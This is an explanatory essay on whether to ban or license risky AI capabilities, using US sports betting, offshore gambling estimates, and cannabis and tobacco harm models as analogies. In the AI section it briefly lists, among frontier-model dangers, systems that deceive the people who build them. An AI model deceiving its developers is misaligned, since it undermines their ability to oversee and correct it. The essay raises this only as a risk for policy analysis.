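# What gambling legalization shows about banning or licensing risky AI capabilities

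## Bans and licences as two ways to control a risky product

Some people will gamble or take drugs whatever the law says, but a legislature can decide who may lawfully supply these products and on what terms. A ban allows no one to supply them, while a licence, which a regulator can withdraw, allows a supplier to do so under enforceable conditions. The United States has tried both for sports betting. A federal law kept most states from allowing it until the Supreme Court struck the law down in 2018, and 39 states now permit it. Lawmakers face a similar choice over some AI capabilities, such as turning a stranger's holiday photo into a sexual image or helping someone plan a cyberattack.

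An essay in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, acknowledges that a ban on online gambling would reduce the number of bettors and make the habit seem less normal. But it argues that many bettors would switch to unregulated operators, and that the people most at risk would become even less likely to get treatment. The essay recommends banning online casinos, whose slot machines it considers far more addictive than sports betting, and keeping sports betting legal under tighter rules. In a single month, it notes, Pennsylvania residents lost $27 million on sports betting and $238 million in online casinos.

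The economists Auriol, Mesnard and Perrault (2023), in *Weeding out the dealers?*, model the same trade-off for cannabis. They conclude that prohibition lowers total consumption but strengthens illegal sellers, and that legal supply does the reverse. Matching the black market's old price is not enough to drive dealers out, because those who faced little competition under prohibition can cut their prices and still profit. Using American data, they estimate that legal cannabis would have to sell for about $98 an ounce to drive dealers out, which would raise consumption by 53% to 91%. These figures are simulated, but consumption rose by almost 60% in Colorado and Oregon, where legal cannabis sold for around $135 an ounce.

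### Licences and the weaker duties

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, define licensing as authority to do something that the law otherwise forbids. A licensing law therefore bans the activity for everyone without a licence. To sell a vaccine in the United States, for example, a manufacturer must send the Food and Drug Administration its laboratory and clinical studies and draft labels, then wait for a review and sometimes an inspection. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, call this kind of licence approval regulation, because the government's permission depends on experiments that the product must pass. They doubt that simply copying it would suit the most advanced AI.

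People often say "licence" when they mean a lighter control, such as registration, disclosure or an audit. Registration requires a supplier to give information to the government. For instance, someone who agrees to act for a foreign government in the United States must register with the Justice Department within ten days. Disclosure requires a supplier to give information to the public. In an audit, an examiner from inside or outside the supplier's staff checks whether a product does what the supplier claims or meets a set standard. A regulator with only these tools can learn a good deal and punish a supplier who breaks the rules, but has no general power to refuse permission to one who complies.

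Regulatory labels are unreliable, as Guha and colleagues point out. American pesticide "registration" depends on an agency's weighing of costs and benefits, so it is effectively a licence. A licence can also amount to a ban for everyone except the few large firms that can afford to meet its conditions. It is safer to ask whether a regulator can refuse approval and how many suppliers could ever get it.

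### How a sports bet makes money

A sportsbook is a business that takes bets on sports at odds it sets. Brown and Ohl (2026) describe the standard case in *Tax Design and Incidence in Sports Betting*. Two evenly matched teams play, and bettors stake $110 on each, so the sportsbook takes in $220. It pays the winning side $210, which is the $110 stake plus $100 in winnings, and keeps $10 whichever team wins.

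If two people bet on opposite sides of a game, each risking $110 to win $100, the sportsbook takes in $220, pays the winner $210 and keeps $10. The $220 is the handle, the total amount wagered. The $10 is gross gaming revenue, which is what the operator keeps after paying winners and the usual base for gambling taxes. If the state taxes revenue at 20%, it collects $2, and the sportsbook has $8 left for advertising, staff and everything else. Brown and Ohl treat $10 divided by $220, or 4.5%, as the price of betting a dollar. A bettor who risks $110 to win $100 must win more than 52.4% of the time to make money, and guessing at even matches wins 50% of the time.

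Americans on average lose more than this example suggests, about 9.5 cents of each dollar they bet. They bet over $165 billion a year, which leaves sportsbooks with just under $16 billion. The total amount bet, called the handle, is thus about ten times revenue, and the two are easy to confuse because both are measured in dollars. Brown and Ohl, borrowing a comparison from a 1979 paper, note that nobody would count the full value of the houses an estate agent sells as the agent's revenue.

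An offshore operator is a gambling site that serves a country's residents without a licence there, usually from abroad. It can offer the same $110 bet and keep the same $10, and the state gets none of it. The site may well be licensed elsewhere, but Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, holds that a foreign licence gives no permission to serve British consumers.

Regulators describe the balance between the licensed and unlicensed markets by channelisation, the share of all gambling that takes place with licensed operators. If bettors stake $220 with a licensed sportsbook and $80 offshore, channelisation is 220 out of 300, or 73%. If licensed betting then grows to $720 while offshore betting stays at $80, channelisation rises to 90%. A high rate therefore doesn't show that the unlicensed market has shrunk.

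It is also hard to measure, because offshore sites do not report to the regulators whose rules they avoid. The Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* describes one method, which estimates visits to licensed and unlicensed sites from web traffic, compares them, and scales up from the revenue that licensed firms report. Each estimate has a wide margin of error, the ratio between them has a wider one, and nobody knows how far spending per visit differs between the two kinds of site. On £6.9 billion of licensed online revenue, an error of half a percentage point changes the result by £34.5 million. For Sweden, SBC News (2026), a trade outlet, reported a national rate of 84%, with estimates of 78% from a web-traffic method and 89% from another method. A change of two or three points from one year to the next may therefore be measurement error.

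### Banning an AI model and banning a use

A risky AI capability is something an AI system can do, or that people can use it for, that could seriously harm its users or others. The range is wide. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 30 nations and international organisations support, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. One example of misuse is a nudification app, which uses AI to make sexual images of real people from ordinary photographs. At the other end of the range are the dangers that Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These dangers include large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and systems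 that deceive the people who build them.

A legislature that wants to ban a capability has to decide exactly what to forbid. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) separates prohibitions on what a system can do, on a particular application, and on a harmful result, however it is caused. The difference between the first two matters most in practice. If the law bans a model, no one may build or supply it, even for harmless work, whereas a ban on a use makes only that application illegal and leaves the model on the market. A ban on nudification apps, for example, is a ban on a use, so the underlying image generator can still legally be used to retouch photos.

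Anyone who bans or restricts models needs a test for which models the rule covers, and there are few good tests. SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models, used training computation as its test, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that gets better answers by spending more computation on each question, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that o1-mini almost certainly fell outside the bill's definition, though it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

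Rules about uses avoid that problem, but someone has to find violators one service or one user at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such rules impose compliance costs on everyone who adopts AI, which indirectly holds back developers, and that many of the worst uses, including identity fraud and distributing child sexual abuse material, are already illegal. They would rather regulate the few large companies that build frontier models. Several bills to license AI developers take a partly similar approach.

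Bans on models and bans on uses also differ in when they can work. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that once a developer has trained a dangerous model, verifying that every copy is gone is prohibitively difficult. Containing the model would then mean controlling any hardware that could run it, which is much harder than restricting training. If that is right, a ban on a model has to take effect before anyone trains it, because a later ban would mean policing copies. A ban on a use can still do some good after the model exists.

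### The four outcomes

Four outcomes show what a ban or a licence has achieved: unlicensed use, harm, revenue and oversight. Unlicensed use is how much of the product people still get from suppliers outside the law, which under a ban is all use. Harm includes harm to users and to everybody else, whichever supplier it came from. Revenue is what the state collects in taxes and fees. Oversight is what a regulator can see and change. For example, the City Journal essay proposes heavy fines for sportsbooks that fail to flag customers who deposit money a dozen times in a day. A regulator can impose that rule on a firm with a licence to lose, but an offshore site can ignore it.

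A policy that improves one outcome can worsen another. Auriol and colleagues find that a government trying to maximise tax revenue from cannabis will generally have legal and illegal markets side by side, because the price that drives out dealers is usually well below the price that raises the most tax. A legislature that says it wants to end illegal supply and also fund its schools may have to choose which goal to put first.

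### Comparing harm under a ban and under a licence

Intuition is least reliable about harm, because a licence can make each unit of use safer and still raise total harm by increasing use. *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime* (MacCoun and Martin, 2008) defines the total harm from a drug as the average harm per dose, times the number of users, times the quantity each one takes. The last two factors give total use, so total harm is total use times harm per unit of use.

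To compare the two policies, split use by supplier. Let U0 be unlicensed use under a ban, and b the harm that each unit of it does. After a licence, some unlicensed use remains, U1, at the same harm b per unit, and licensed use L appears, at harm a per unit. Then:

- Harm under the ban: U0 × b
- Harm under the licence: (U1 × b) + (L × a)

The licence does less harm when (U1 × b) + (L × a) is smaller than U0 × b. Subtract U1 × b from both sides, divide by L and by b, and the condition becomes:

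a/b < (U0 − U1)/L

The left side is the harm from a unit of licensed use relative to that from a unit of unlicensed use. The right side is the unlicensed use that the licence removed, as a share of the licensed use it created.

Suppose, as an invented example, that unlicensed use is 100 under a ban, and that a licence cuts it to 70 while licensed use reaches 300. The right-hand side is then 30/300, or one tenth, so a licensed unit must do less than a tenth of the harm of an unlicensed one for the licence to reduce total harm. If it does a fifth of the harm, total harm rises from 100b to 130b. A regulator could still report channelisation of 81%, since 300 of the 370 units are licensed.

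The result depends mostly on how many of the licensed customers are new. If licensed use had reached only 60 units, licensing would reduce total harm as long as a licensed unit was less than half as harmful as an illegal one. If it had reached 30, with every customer coming from the illegal market, any improvement in safety would be enough. *Debunking the claim that abstinence is usually healthier for smokers than switching*, a 2009 paper on tobacco, states the same condition in terms of people. If the safer product carries a fraction x of the original risk, each smoker who switches offsets the harm to (1 − x)/x newcomers. At x = 0.01 that is 99 newcomers, which is why the safer product looks so good in that case. At x = 0.1 it is nine, exactly the ratio in the invented example, where 270 units of use are new and 30 moved from the illegal market.

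If licensing leaves unlicensed use unchanged, any harm from the licensed product adds to the total, even if that harm is small. The City Journal essay argues that something like this has happened with American gambling, where the illegal market thrives because more people than ever are betting and some of their bets go to illegal operators.

The comparison leaves out the benefits of lawful use, which is a large omission. Most people who bet do so without trouble and presumably enjoy it, and an AI model that could help a criminal may help a great many other people with their work. Those benefits might make a licence the better policy even if it fails the harm test. The comparison also leaves out tax revenue and any view that the conduct is wrong in itself or a right in itself. MacCoun and Martin set such views aside because no count of consequences will change the mind of a person who holds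 them.

The values of a and b aren't fixed either. Harm is concentrated among the heaviest users, so the effect of a licence depends heavily on who switches. Sweden's regulator found that the main customers of unlicensed sites were people who had excluded themselves from licensed sites or been suspended by them. If casual bettors switch and addicted ones don't, the average harm among the remaining unlicensed users rises, which raises b, and the simple formula makes licensing look better than it is. Prohibition can also raise b. MacCoun and Martin report a review of nearly 50 categories of drug harm, which found that over half came mainly from the drugs' illegal status or from enforcement of the law. A licence would remove part of that harm for users who switch, and lighter enforcement might remove some for those who don't.

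Average harm is a good measure for a product like betting, which does its damage gradually, but a poor one when a single use could be catastrophic or the product can't be recalled. If one copy of a dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe, cutting unlicensed use from 100 to 70 may barely reduce the risk, and the ratio of a to b is little help in judging which policy is safer.

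## The US federal ban on sports betting, 1992 to 2018

Legal gambling has spread across the United States three times, and the first two waves ended in near-total prohibition. *The Third Wave of Legal Gambling* (Rose, 2010) starts with the lotteries that colonial and early state governments licensed when there were too few banks to finance roads or mortgages. Operators paid a fee, but no government official checked their books, and some sold tickets for months and then vanished without holding a draw. Reformers wrote lottery bans into state constitutions, and by 1862 every state except Missouri and Kentucky had banned lotteries altogether.

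Gambling came back with the Civil War. Southern states licensed lotteries to raise money, and casinos ran openly across much of the West. The biggest operator, the Louisiana Lottery, bribed its state's legislature and sold tickets nationwide, including in states that had made selling them a crime. Those states couldn't stop it, but Congress could because the Lottery depended on the mail and accounted for 45% of the New Orleans post office's business. In 1890 Congress barred lottery material from the mail. The company moved to Honduras, and in 1895 Congress also barred imports of foreign lottery material, which ended the business, according to *Incentive-Compatible Solutions to Illicit Online Activity*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics. States were also closing casinos and racetracks, and by 1910 almost no legal gambling remained.

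Rose thinks that prohibition and legalization lead to each other. Under a ban, many people gamble anyway and some officials take bribes, so voters come to see legalization as a cure for corruption. Once one game is legal, the moral case against the others weakens, and neighbouring states copy it to keep their residents' money at home. Then a scandal brings the bans back. Two full cycles are weak evidence for a general rule, and both collapses followed scandals at poorly supervised operators, so they are a poor guide to how a strict licence would end. But the third wave did begin much as he describes. Nevada legalized casinos in 1931, New Hampshire opened a state lottery in 1964, and New Jersey approved casinos for Atlantic City in 1976. By the 1990s sports betting looked like the next game to follow, and Congress stepped in.

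### A law against state permission

The Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act of 1992 (PASPA) stopped states from lifting their bans on sports betting, which state laws already prohibited in most of the country. Justice Samuel Alito described its terms in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court decision that ended it. A state could not "sponsor, operate, advertise, promote, license, or authorize" betting on sports contests, and a private business could not run such betting under a state's authority. PASPA did not make taking a bet a federal crime, but it let the Attorney General and the sports leagues ask a civil court for an order against a violation. Senator Bill Bradley, a sponsor of the bill and a former basketball star, said the law would protect the integrity of sports. The Justice Department opposed the bill.

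PASPA let four states keep the forms of sports betting they had already allowed. Nevada had sportsbooks in its casinos, while Delaware, Montana and Oregon had allowed sports lotteries or betting pools. The law also gave New Jersey a year to legalize sports betting in Atlantic City, but the state did not do so.

Two other federal laws dealt with remote betting. The Wire Act of 1961, which Congress passed to weaken organized crime, prohibits betting businesses from taking sports bets over interstate communication lines. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 barred banks and other financial institutions from processing payments for unlicensed gambling sites. Neither law made placing a bet a crime. In 2011 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the Wire Act covered only sports betting. This left the limits on sports betting in place but cleared the way for Nevada, New Jersey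 and Delaware to license other online gambling, including poker.

### Bookmakers and offshore websites

Sports betting continued throughout the ban. In 1999 the National Gambling Impact Study Commission, a nine-member panel created by Congress, described illegal sports betting as easy, widely accepted and unlikely to lead to prosecution. Newspapers printed the Las Vegas odds in most of the 48 states where betting was illegal. A witness at the Commission's 1998 hearing quoted a Boston College football player caught up in a betting scandal as saying it had never occurred to him that betting was against the law.

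Illegal bookmakers ran a steady but risky business. In *Illegal Sports Bookmakers*, the economist Koleman Strumpf estimates that a large one made around $1 million a year in profit. He also finds that illegal bookmakers moved their odds almost in step with the legal market, so their customers got roughly the same odds as bettors in Nevada. Some politicians thought Nevada's legal betting was part of the problem. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2000, the sponsor of a bill to end legal betting on college sports rejected any firm distinction between the legal and illegal trades. Congress did not end Nevada's legal betting.

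Gambling websites appeared in the summer of 1995. The Commission counted 53 online sportsbooks in May 1998 and 139 a year later, most of them based abroad and licensed by governments such as Antigua's. A local bookmaker could also use a foreign site as his back office. Larry Tillery's operation in Texas, for example, sent its customers to a website registered in Costa Rica, according to The Nevada Independent.

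Prosecutors could arrest offshore operators who entered the United States, but they couldn't close a business in Antigua. By 1999 the Justice Department had arrested, or issued warrants for, 22 internet gambling operators. One of them, Jay Cohen, came home from Antigua to fight the charges, and a New York jury convicted him under the Wire Act in 2000. The most damaging case came in April 2011, when federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against eleven people, including the founders of PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker, the largest poker sites serving Americans. The charges included bank fraud, money laundering and breaches of the 2006 payments law. Prosecutors alleged that the sites had disguised players' deposits as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls so that banks would process them. PokerStars and Full Tilt stopped offering Americans games for money.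 As with the Louisiana Lottery, the government hurt operators most when they depended on a service inside the country. But bettors could still pay local bookmakers in cash, and offshore sports betting continued.

### How much people bet illegally

Nobody knows how large the illegal market was. In 1985, law-enforcement officials told a presidential commission on organized crime that Americans illegally bet about $40 billion a year on sports, but said they couldn't determine an exact figure (Los Angeles Times, *Estimate of $40 Billion Bet Illegally on Sports Stuns Reagan Commission*).

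A widely repeated estimate of illegal sports betting, $80 billion to $380 billion a year, came from the 1999 Commission, which cited a newspaper article. A 2014 Slate investigation, since reposted under the title *When Was Sports Gambling Made Illegal*, found that the article was an Associated Press report on one of the Commission's own hearings. At that hearing, a staff member mentioned a study that put the market at about $88 billion, and a Las Vegas bookmaker cited estimates from $50 billion to $250 billion. John Wilhelm, a member of the Commission, then remarked in passing that the total was somewhere within "$80 to $380 billion", depending on whose guess one took. The Associated Press reported his range, which the Commission then cited. Slate could find no source for his upper figure.

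In 2014 Adam Silver, commissioner of the National Basketball Association, called in the New York Times for sports betting to be legalized. He wrote that there was "no solid data" on illegal betting but cited an estimate of nearly $400 billion, according to GBH's *NBA Commissioner Thinks Gambling on Games Should Be Legal* (2014). When Slate asked for the source of the estimate, a spokesman pointed to the 1999 report.

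The American Gaming Association, the casino industry's trade body, preferred a lower figure of about $150 billion. According to an economist writing for Ohio State University (2018), the association took the $80 billion at the bottom of the 1999 range and scaled it up by growth in GDP. This method assumes that illegal betting grew at the same rate as the economy despite the arrival of online sportsbooks, the 2006 payments law and the poker indictments. Fortune (2016) reported the association's estimates for 2014 and 2015 as nearly $145 billion and $149 billion. If the association used the same method for those years, the increase reflects only the growth of the economy.

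The economist also made a calculation from British betting. Britons legally bet about £10 billion a year. At the same rate per person, Americans would bet about $67 billion, given populations of 66 million and 327 million and an exchange rate of $1.36 to the pound. This was a forecast of a legal US market, not an estimate of the illegal one, and it was much too low, since Americans now bet more than twice as much with licensed sportsbooks.

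All these figures also measure handle, the total amount bet, rather than revenue, so they overstate the size of the business. In fiscal 1998 Nevada's sportsbooks kept $77.4 million of the $2.3 billion they took in bets, or about 3.4%. If illegal bookmakers kept the same share, the Commission's range implies that bettors lost between $2.7 billion and $13 billion a year.

Nevada's handle is the only one of these totals based on bets at licensed sportsbooks. Comparing harm under a ban with harm under licensing requires knowing how much unlicensed use occurs under the ban, and for American sports betting that amount is unknown. It is also impossible to say whether illegal betting grew or shrank while PASPA was in force.

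### What the ban achieved

Measurable betting stayed small. *Legalizing Sports Betting in the United States* (Minton 2018), a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that Nevada took about $4.9 billion in bets in 2017. *Sports Betting Across Borders* (Goss and Mangrum 2026), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses consumer spending data to estimate that sportsbook spending rose roughly tenfold once a state legalized betting. Such data would not show cash handed to a bookmaker, so the rise could mean that the ban had deterred many people or that it had hidden their betting. The old estimates are too poor to settle which.

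Critics of the ban are more certain. Minton writes that PASPA did little to stop people from gambling on sports, and *Legalized Sports Wagering in America*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, adds that it forced bettors to use unlicensed offshore sites and private pools. People who bet outside the exempted states did use illegal suppliers, because there were no legal ones. That doesn't show whether the ban deterred many others from betting at all. Minton's main evidence on that question is the Commission's range of $80 billion to $380 billion.

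The costs to the states are clearer, because only the exempted ones could tax sports betting. Federal law taxes illegal bets at 2% of the amount staked, against 0.25% for legal ones, but the tax was almost impossible to collect from offshore operators. ICLE argues that this let them offer better odds or bigger bonuses.

No regulator supervised the people taking the bets, either, so nobody could order a bookmaker to check a customer's age or pay a disputed win. Wilhelm made his remark about the size of the market in an argument over this lack of supervision. Another commissioner had suggested that the gambling industry do more about addiction to sports betting, and Wilhelm replied that he saw no way to make "the neighborhood bookie" share the responsibility. Art Manteris, who ran sportsbooks in Las Vegas, told a columnist who now writes for The Nevada Independent that he would have welcomed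 the law if he were an illegal bookmaker. The columnist notes that Manteris's employers didn't mind the law either, because it exempted them.

### New Jersey and the Supreme Court

By 2011 Atlantic City's casinos faced strong competition from other states, and New Jersey regretted not legalizing sports betting in the year PASPA had given it to do so. Its voters amended the state constitution to allow sports betting, and in 2012 the legislature authorized it. The National Collegiate Athletic Association and the major professional leagues sued. New Jersey argued that PASPA was unconstitutional, citing Supreme Court rulings that Congress may not "commandeer" the states. In the leading case, from 1992, the Court had struck down a law that made states either take ownership of radioactive waste or regulate it as Congress instructed.

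The lower courts sided with the leagues. The appeals court reasoned that PASPA did not require the states "to lift a finger". It only forbade them to authorize betting, and repealing an old ban would not count as authorizing it. When the federal government's lawyers urged the Supreme Court not to take the case, they also said that New Jersey could repeal its prohibitions "in whole or in part". The Court declined to hear the case.

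New Jersey acted on their statement in 2014 by repealing its prohibitions, but only for people aged 21 or over who bet at a racetrack or an Atlantic City casino, and not for games involving New Jersey college teams. The same plaintiffs sued and won again. This time the appeals court decided that a selective repeal did amount to authorization, and it declined to say how much of a ban a state could repeal without authorizing betting.

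The Supreme Court took the second case and reversed the decision on May 14, 2018. Alito reasoned that a state "authorizes" betting when it lifts a ban, because people gain a permission they lacked, whereas nobody would say that a state authorizes its residents to brush their teeth, which it never forbade. PASPA therefore obliged states to keep their bans. Seven justices agreed that Congress had no power to impose that obligation, because the Constitution lets it regulate people but not give orders to state legislatures. Alito saw no difference between ordering a state to pass a law and forbidding it to pass one. The leagues' side also argued that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Alito answered that it does so only when it regulates private actors, and that this provision was addressed to states.

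Six justices also struck down the rest of the Act, reasoning that Congress would not have wanted it on its own. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented and would have kept the remaining parts.

The Court objected to how Congress had imposed the ban, and its reasoning did not depend on whether the ban had reduced betting or harm. Alito wrote that Congress could regulate sports gambling directly. PASPA had cost the federal government little because states enforced their own gambling laws with their own police and courts. A direct federal ban on sportsbooks would probably have survived the challenge, but federal agents and prosecutors would have had to enforce it.

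The ruling let each state repeal its own ban and write its own rules. It did not by itself legalize betting anywhere (Los Angeles Times, *Supreme Court rules on sports betting*, 2018).

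## Offshore betting after US states began to license

By 2022, 36 states and the District of Columbia had legalized sports betting, as the Supreme Court had allowed them to do. Many of those states had argued that legalization would drive out the bookmakers who served Americans from Curaçao, Costa Rica, Panama and Antigua. The gambling industry had made a similar argument to the Supreme Court, according to a 2024 Washington Post article in the NZ Herald. Economists have since measured the growth in licensed betting fairly well. Estimates of offshore betting are much less reliable, and nearly all of them come from people with an interest in the result.

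### How much betting grew

Goss and Mangrum estimated the tenfold rise in sportsbook spending using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that had not. Average spending rose by $46 per person per quarter, from $2.50 before legalization. That is closer to a nineteenfold rise, so the two figures must come from different calculations, but the increase is very large by either.

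A small group of people accounts for the extra money. Legalization raised the share of the population that deposits money with a sportsbook in a given quarter by only 3.1 percentage points. If all the extra money came from these new bettors, each would be spending nearly $1,500 a quarter. The actual figure is probably lower, since people who already bet may have started betting more.

Some of the money came from states where sports betting was still illegal. Licensed sportsbooks check where bettors are, not where they live, so someone from a state with a ban can drive across the border, open an account and bet. DraftKings, one of the largest American sportsbooks, tells its customers this. In counties within 15 miles of a legal state, the rise in spending was about 14% as large as in the legal states themselves, and the effect faded to roughly nothing at 60 miles. Missouri's ban was therefore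 easy for many residents to get around before the state legalized betting, because its two largest population centres sit on the borders of legal states. Most Californians live too far from a border for the trip to be worthwhile.

Comparing states that legalized betting with states that kept a ban also understates the effect of legalization if people in the ban states are betting across the border. Goss and Mangrum find that correcting for this raises the estimated effect on the share of people betting by 6%.

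### Whether offshore betting fell

The American Gaming Association, which produces the best-known figures, estimated in 2022 that Americans bet $63.8 billion a year with illegal bookmakers and offshore sites. By 2025 its estimate had risen to about $84 billion, according to Legal Sports Report's *Illegal Sports Betting Share Falling As Legal Market Grows*. But the association also reported that the illegal share of sports betting revenue had fallen from 36% to 24%.

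Illegal betting grew while its share of the market fell, because legal betting grew faster. The amount bet legally rose from about $100 billion to $172 billion, or 72%, while the amount bet illegally rose by 32%. The illegal share of all money bet fell from nearly 40% to 33%. Illegal operators' share of revenue is lower still because, on the 2025 figures, they keep about 6 cents of each dollar bet and licensed operators keep about 9. The 6-cent figure is the same in both surveys, which suggests that the researchers assumed it. Inflation might explain $6 billion of the $20 billion increase in illegal betting, but not the rest.

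The number of people betting illegally seems to have grown as well. The share of all adults betting illegally rose from 9.5% in the 2022 survey to 12.6% in 2025 because more people were betting on sports. Among sports bettors, the share who had used an illegal operator fell from about 49% to 46%, and the share who used only illegal operators fell from 15% to 10%. The Northeast, where legal betting is widely available, overtook the South as the region where people were most likely to bet illegally.

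These numbers are weak evidence. The 2025 survey covered 2,366 adults aged 21 or over, so about 300 would have bet illegally, and a national total in the tens of billions depends on what those 300 remember spending. The Innovation Group, which ran both surveys, adjusted the answers against revenue data from legal markets, but no such data exist for illegal ones. Earlier research by the association also found that more than half of the people who bet with illegal operators believed they were betting legally. The association represents licensed casinos and sportsbooks, and the 2025 figures help it both to ask for a federal crackdown, because the illegal market is large, and to argue that legalization works, because the illegal share is falling.

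The surveys also began too late to cover the years before legalization, since 36 states had already legalized sports betting by the time of the first one. In an earlier, smaller series by the association, the share of online sports bets going to unregulated operators fell from 56% in 2019 to nearly a quarter in 2023. That is decent evidence that many bettors tried licensed apps when they became available, but not that offshore sites took in less money.

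Some of the association's own members give very different figures. In the summer of 2025 the owner of Circa Sportsbook told a Missouri licensing hearing that illegal operators took 75% of all sports bets, and a Churchill Downs executive put the illegal share of revenue at 74%. The title of Pempus's *'Completely Made Up Numbers'* comes from a remark about the industry's estimates by Nigel Eccles, a former FanDuel chief executive.

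### Two estimates of online gambling

Estimates differ most for online gambling as a whole, including casino games. Gaming Compliance International (GCI), a firm that monitors gambling websites, estimated that unlicensed operators won $97.4 billion from Americans in 2025, or 77% of a $125.6 billion market (Pempus, *US Offshore Gambling Growth Outpacing Legal Sites, Report Says*). Regulus Partners, a consultancy, put the US black market that year at $8.8 billion, or 23% of online spending (Walsh 2026, *WGBA Report Puts Illegal Online Gambling At $14bn Across Six Markets*).

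The Campaign for Fairer Gambling paid for the larger estimate. Its founder and funder, Derek Webb, argues that legalization increases total gambling, and therefore harm, while the illegal sector keeps growing. Licensed operators paid for the smaller estimate through the World Gaming and Betting Alliance, whose founding members include bet365, Entain, Flutter and FDJ United, according to *Black Market Captures a Quarter of iGaming Revenue Across Six Major Markets* (Bartram, 2026).

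Different definitions account for little of the gap. Both firms count what players lose, not what they stake. Both exclude prediction markets, where people trade contracts on the outcome of events, as well as daily fantasy sports and sweepstakes casinos, which let players win prizes with tokens. GCI does include online lotteries and cryptocurrency gambling, and Pempus warns that some of the excluded products overlap with offshore sites. Even so, the firms nearly agree on the size of the licensed market, which GCI puts at $28.3 billion and the Regulus percentages imply is just under $30 billion. For unlicensed sites, GCI's figure is eleven times as large as Regulus's.

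The gap seems to come from how each firm measures unlicensed sites. GCI relies on its own monitoring and third-party data. Regulus concedes that black markets are opaque and that its method probably understates them. The firms' estimates for Europe are nearly as far apart. GCI put unlicensed online revenue in the EU at €91.6 billion for 2025 (Tupikova, 2026, *A Report for the Campaign for Fairer Gambling*). A study that Regulus helped produce for the trade body Euromat arrived at €12 billion for Europe (Tupikova, 2026, *Two Black-Market Studies Land in a Day*).

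Neither total is reliable, but the larger is harder to believe because it comes to more than $350 for every adult in the United States, most of whom don't gamble online. Neither funder had much reason to want a small number. Licensed firms cite a big black market when they oppose taxes and restrictions, and campaigners cite one as proof that legalization has failed. The lower estimate therefore runs against its funder's interest, but it may still be much too low. The American Gaming Association's 2022 estimate for illegal online casinos alone was $13.5 billion, well above Regulus's current estimate for casinos and sportsbooks together.

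### Searches, letters and cryptocurrency

Web searches offer some indirect evidence, since the totals are so unreliable. Bovada, a sportsbook based in Curaçao, is among the best-known offshore sites that take American bets. *Black-Market Wagering Site Is Most Often Searched In Non-Legal Betting States* (Dorson, 2025) reports that the Sports Betting Alliance, an industry group, found that people searched for Bovada most heavily in Mississippi, Alabama, Georgia, California and Texas. None of the five had legal statewide online betting, although Mississippi allowed bets in person. People presumably search less for an offshore site when they can use a licensed app.

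An earlier study by Birches Health found a less clear pattern. Bovada searches were heavy in California, but also in Illinois, Ohio and Massachusetts, which license online betting. Dorson points out that Illinois taxes sportsbooks heavily and that the other two have strict rules on responsible gambling. This is weak support for the industry's view that strictness drives customers away, because it is usually possible to find something three states share after seeing the results.

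Low search counts in some legal states may also reflect enforcement, because Bovada had already left several of them. By mid-2024 regulators in Colorado, Connecticut, Louisiana, Michigan, Ohio and West Virginia had sent Bovada cease-and-desist letters, and the company was withdrawing from all six states. Few people had expected a letter to work on a company that had broken American law for years. When the Washington Post asked why Michigan hadn't sent a letter earlier, the chief of staff of the state's gambling regulator said perhaps it should have.

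When Bovada left a state, its customers may have kept betting offshore. Yield Sec, a firm that analyses gambling markets, estimated that nearly 900 illegal sportsbooks and online casinos were targeting Americans. Steve Budin, who ran one of the first offshore sportsbooks, closed it after prosecutors indicted him in 1998, and says that 20 companies immediately opened to replace it. Louisiana wrote to Bovada again in June 2025.

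Finance researchers have used cryptocurrency prices to look for evidence of offshore betting. Someone who wants to bet on an offshore site can buy cryptocurrency with dollars, bet it there, and change any winnings back into dollars. If legal betting becomes available, that person no longer needs the cryptocurrency, and demand for it should fall. *How Do Gambling Laws Influence Cryptocurrency Prices?* (2025) examines price movements around the Supreme Court's decision and the state laws that followed. It estimates that cryptocurrencies lost between 9% and 40% relative to the returns investors would otherwise have expected.

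The direction of that result supports the idea that some bettors left offshore sites, but its size is hard to believe. For an effect that large, offshore betting would have to make up a very large part of the demand for cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency prices also fell for much of 2018 for other reasons. And prices reflect what traders did or expected, and traders could have been wrong about bettors.

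### Do legal and illegal gambling replace or feed each other?

The industry's case for licensing assumes that legal and illegal gambling are substitutes, so that people who can bet legally will bet less illegally. They could instead be complements, so that people who start betting legally go on to bet illegally as well. Newall and Jonsson (2026), in *Gambling industry black market warnings about illegal gambling*, think this second possibility gets too little attention. They point out that companies lobby with the substitution argument under almost any rules. Operators in Canada use it against provincial monopolies, and operators in Sweden, which opened its market to competition in 2019, use it against the bonus limits that came with the reform.

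Newall and Jonsson's main historical example is New York. The state at first allowed betting on horses only at the racetrack, so illegal bookmakers had the advantage of taking bets in customers' own neighbourhoods. Legalizing off-track betting in 1971 should have removed that advantage, but a policy paper later calculated that the illegal market had grown by 62% by 1974. The paper's explanation was that convenient legal betting had attracted people who might not otherwise have gambled, and that some of them moved on to illegal bookmakers as they became more involved.

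It is plausible that a new bettor would learn how odds work from a legal bookmaker, then find that an illegal one will lend him money or keep his winnings off the books. But illegal bookmakers published no accounts in the 1970s, just as they publish none now, so the 62% is also an estimate. Nobody knows how much the illegal market would have grown without off-track betting, and three years in one state can't settle whether legal betting generally increases illegal betting.

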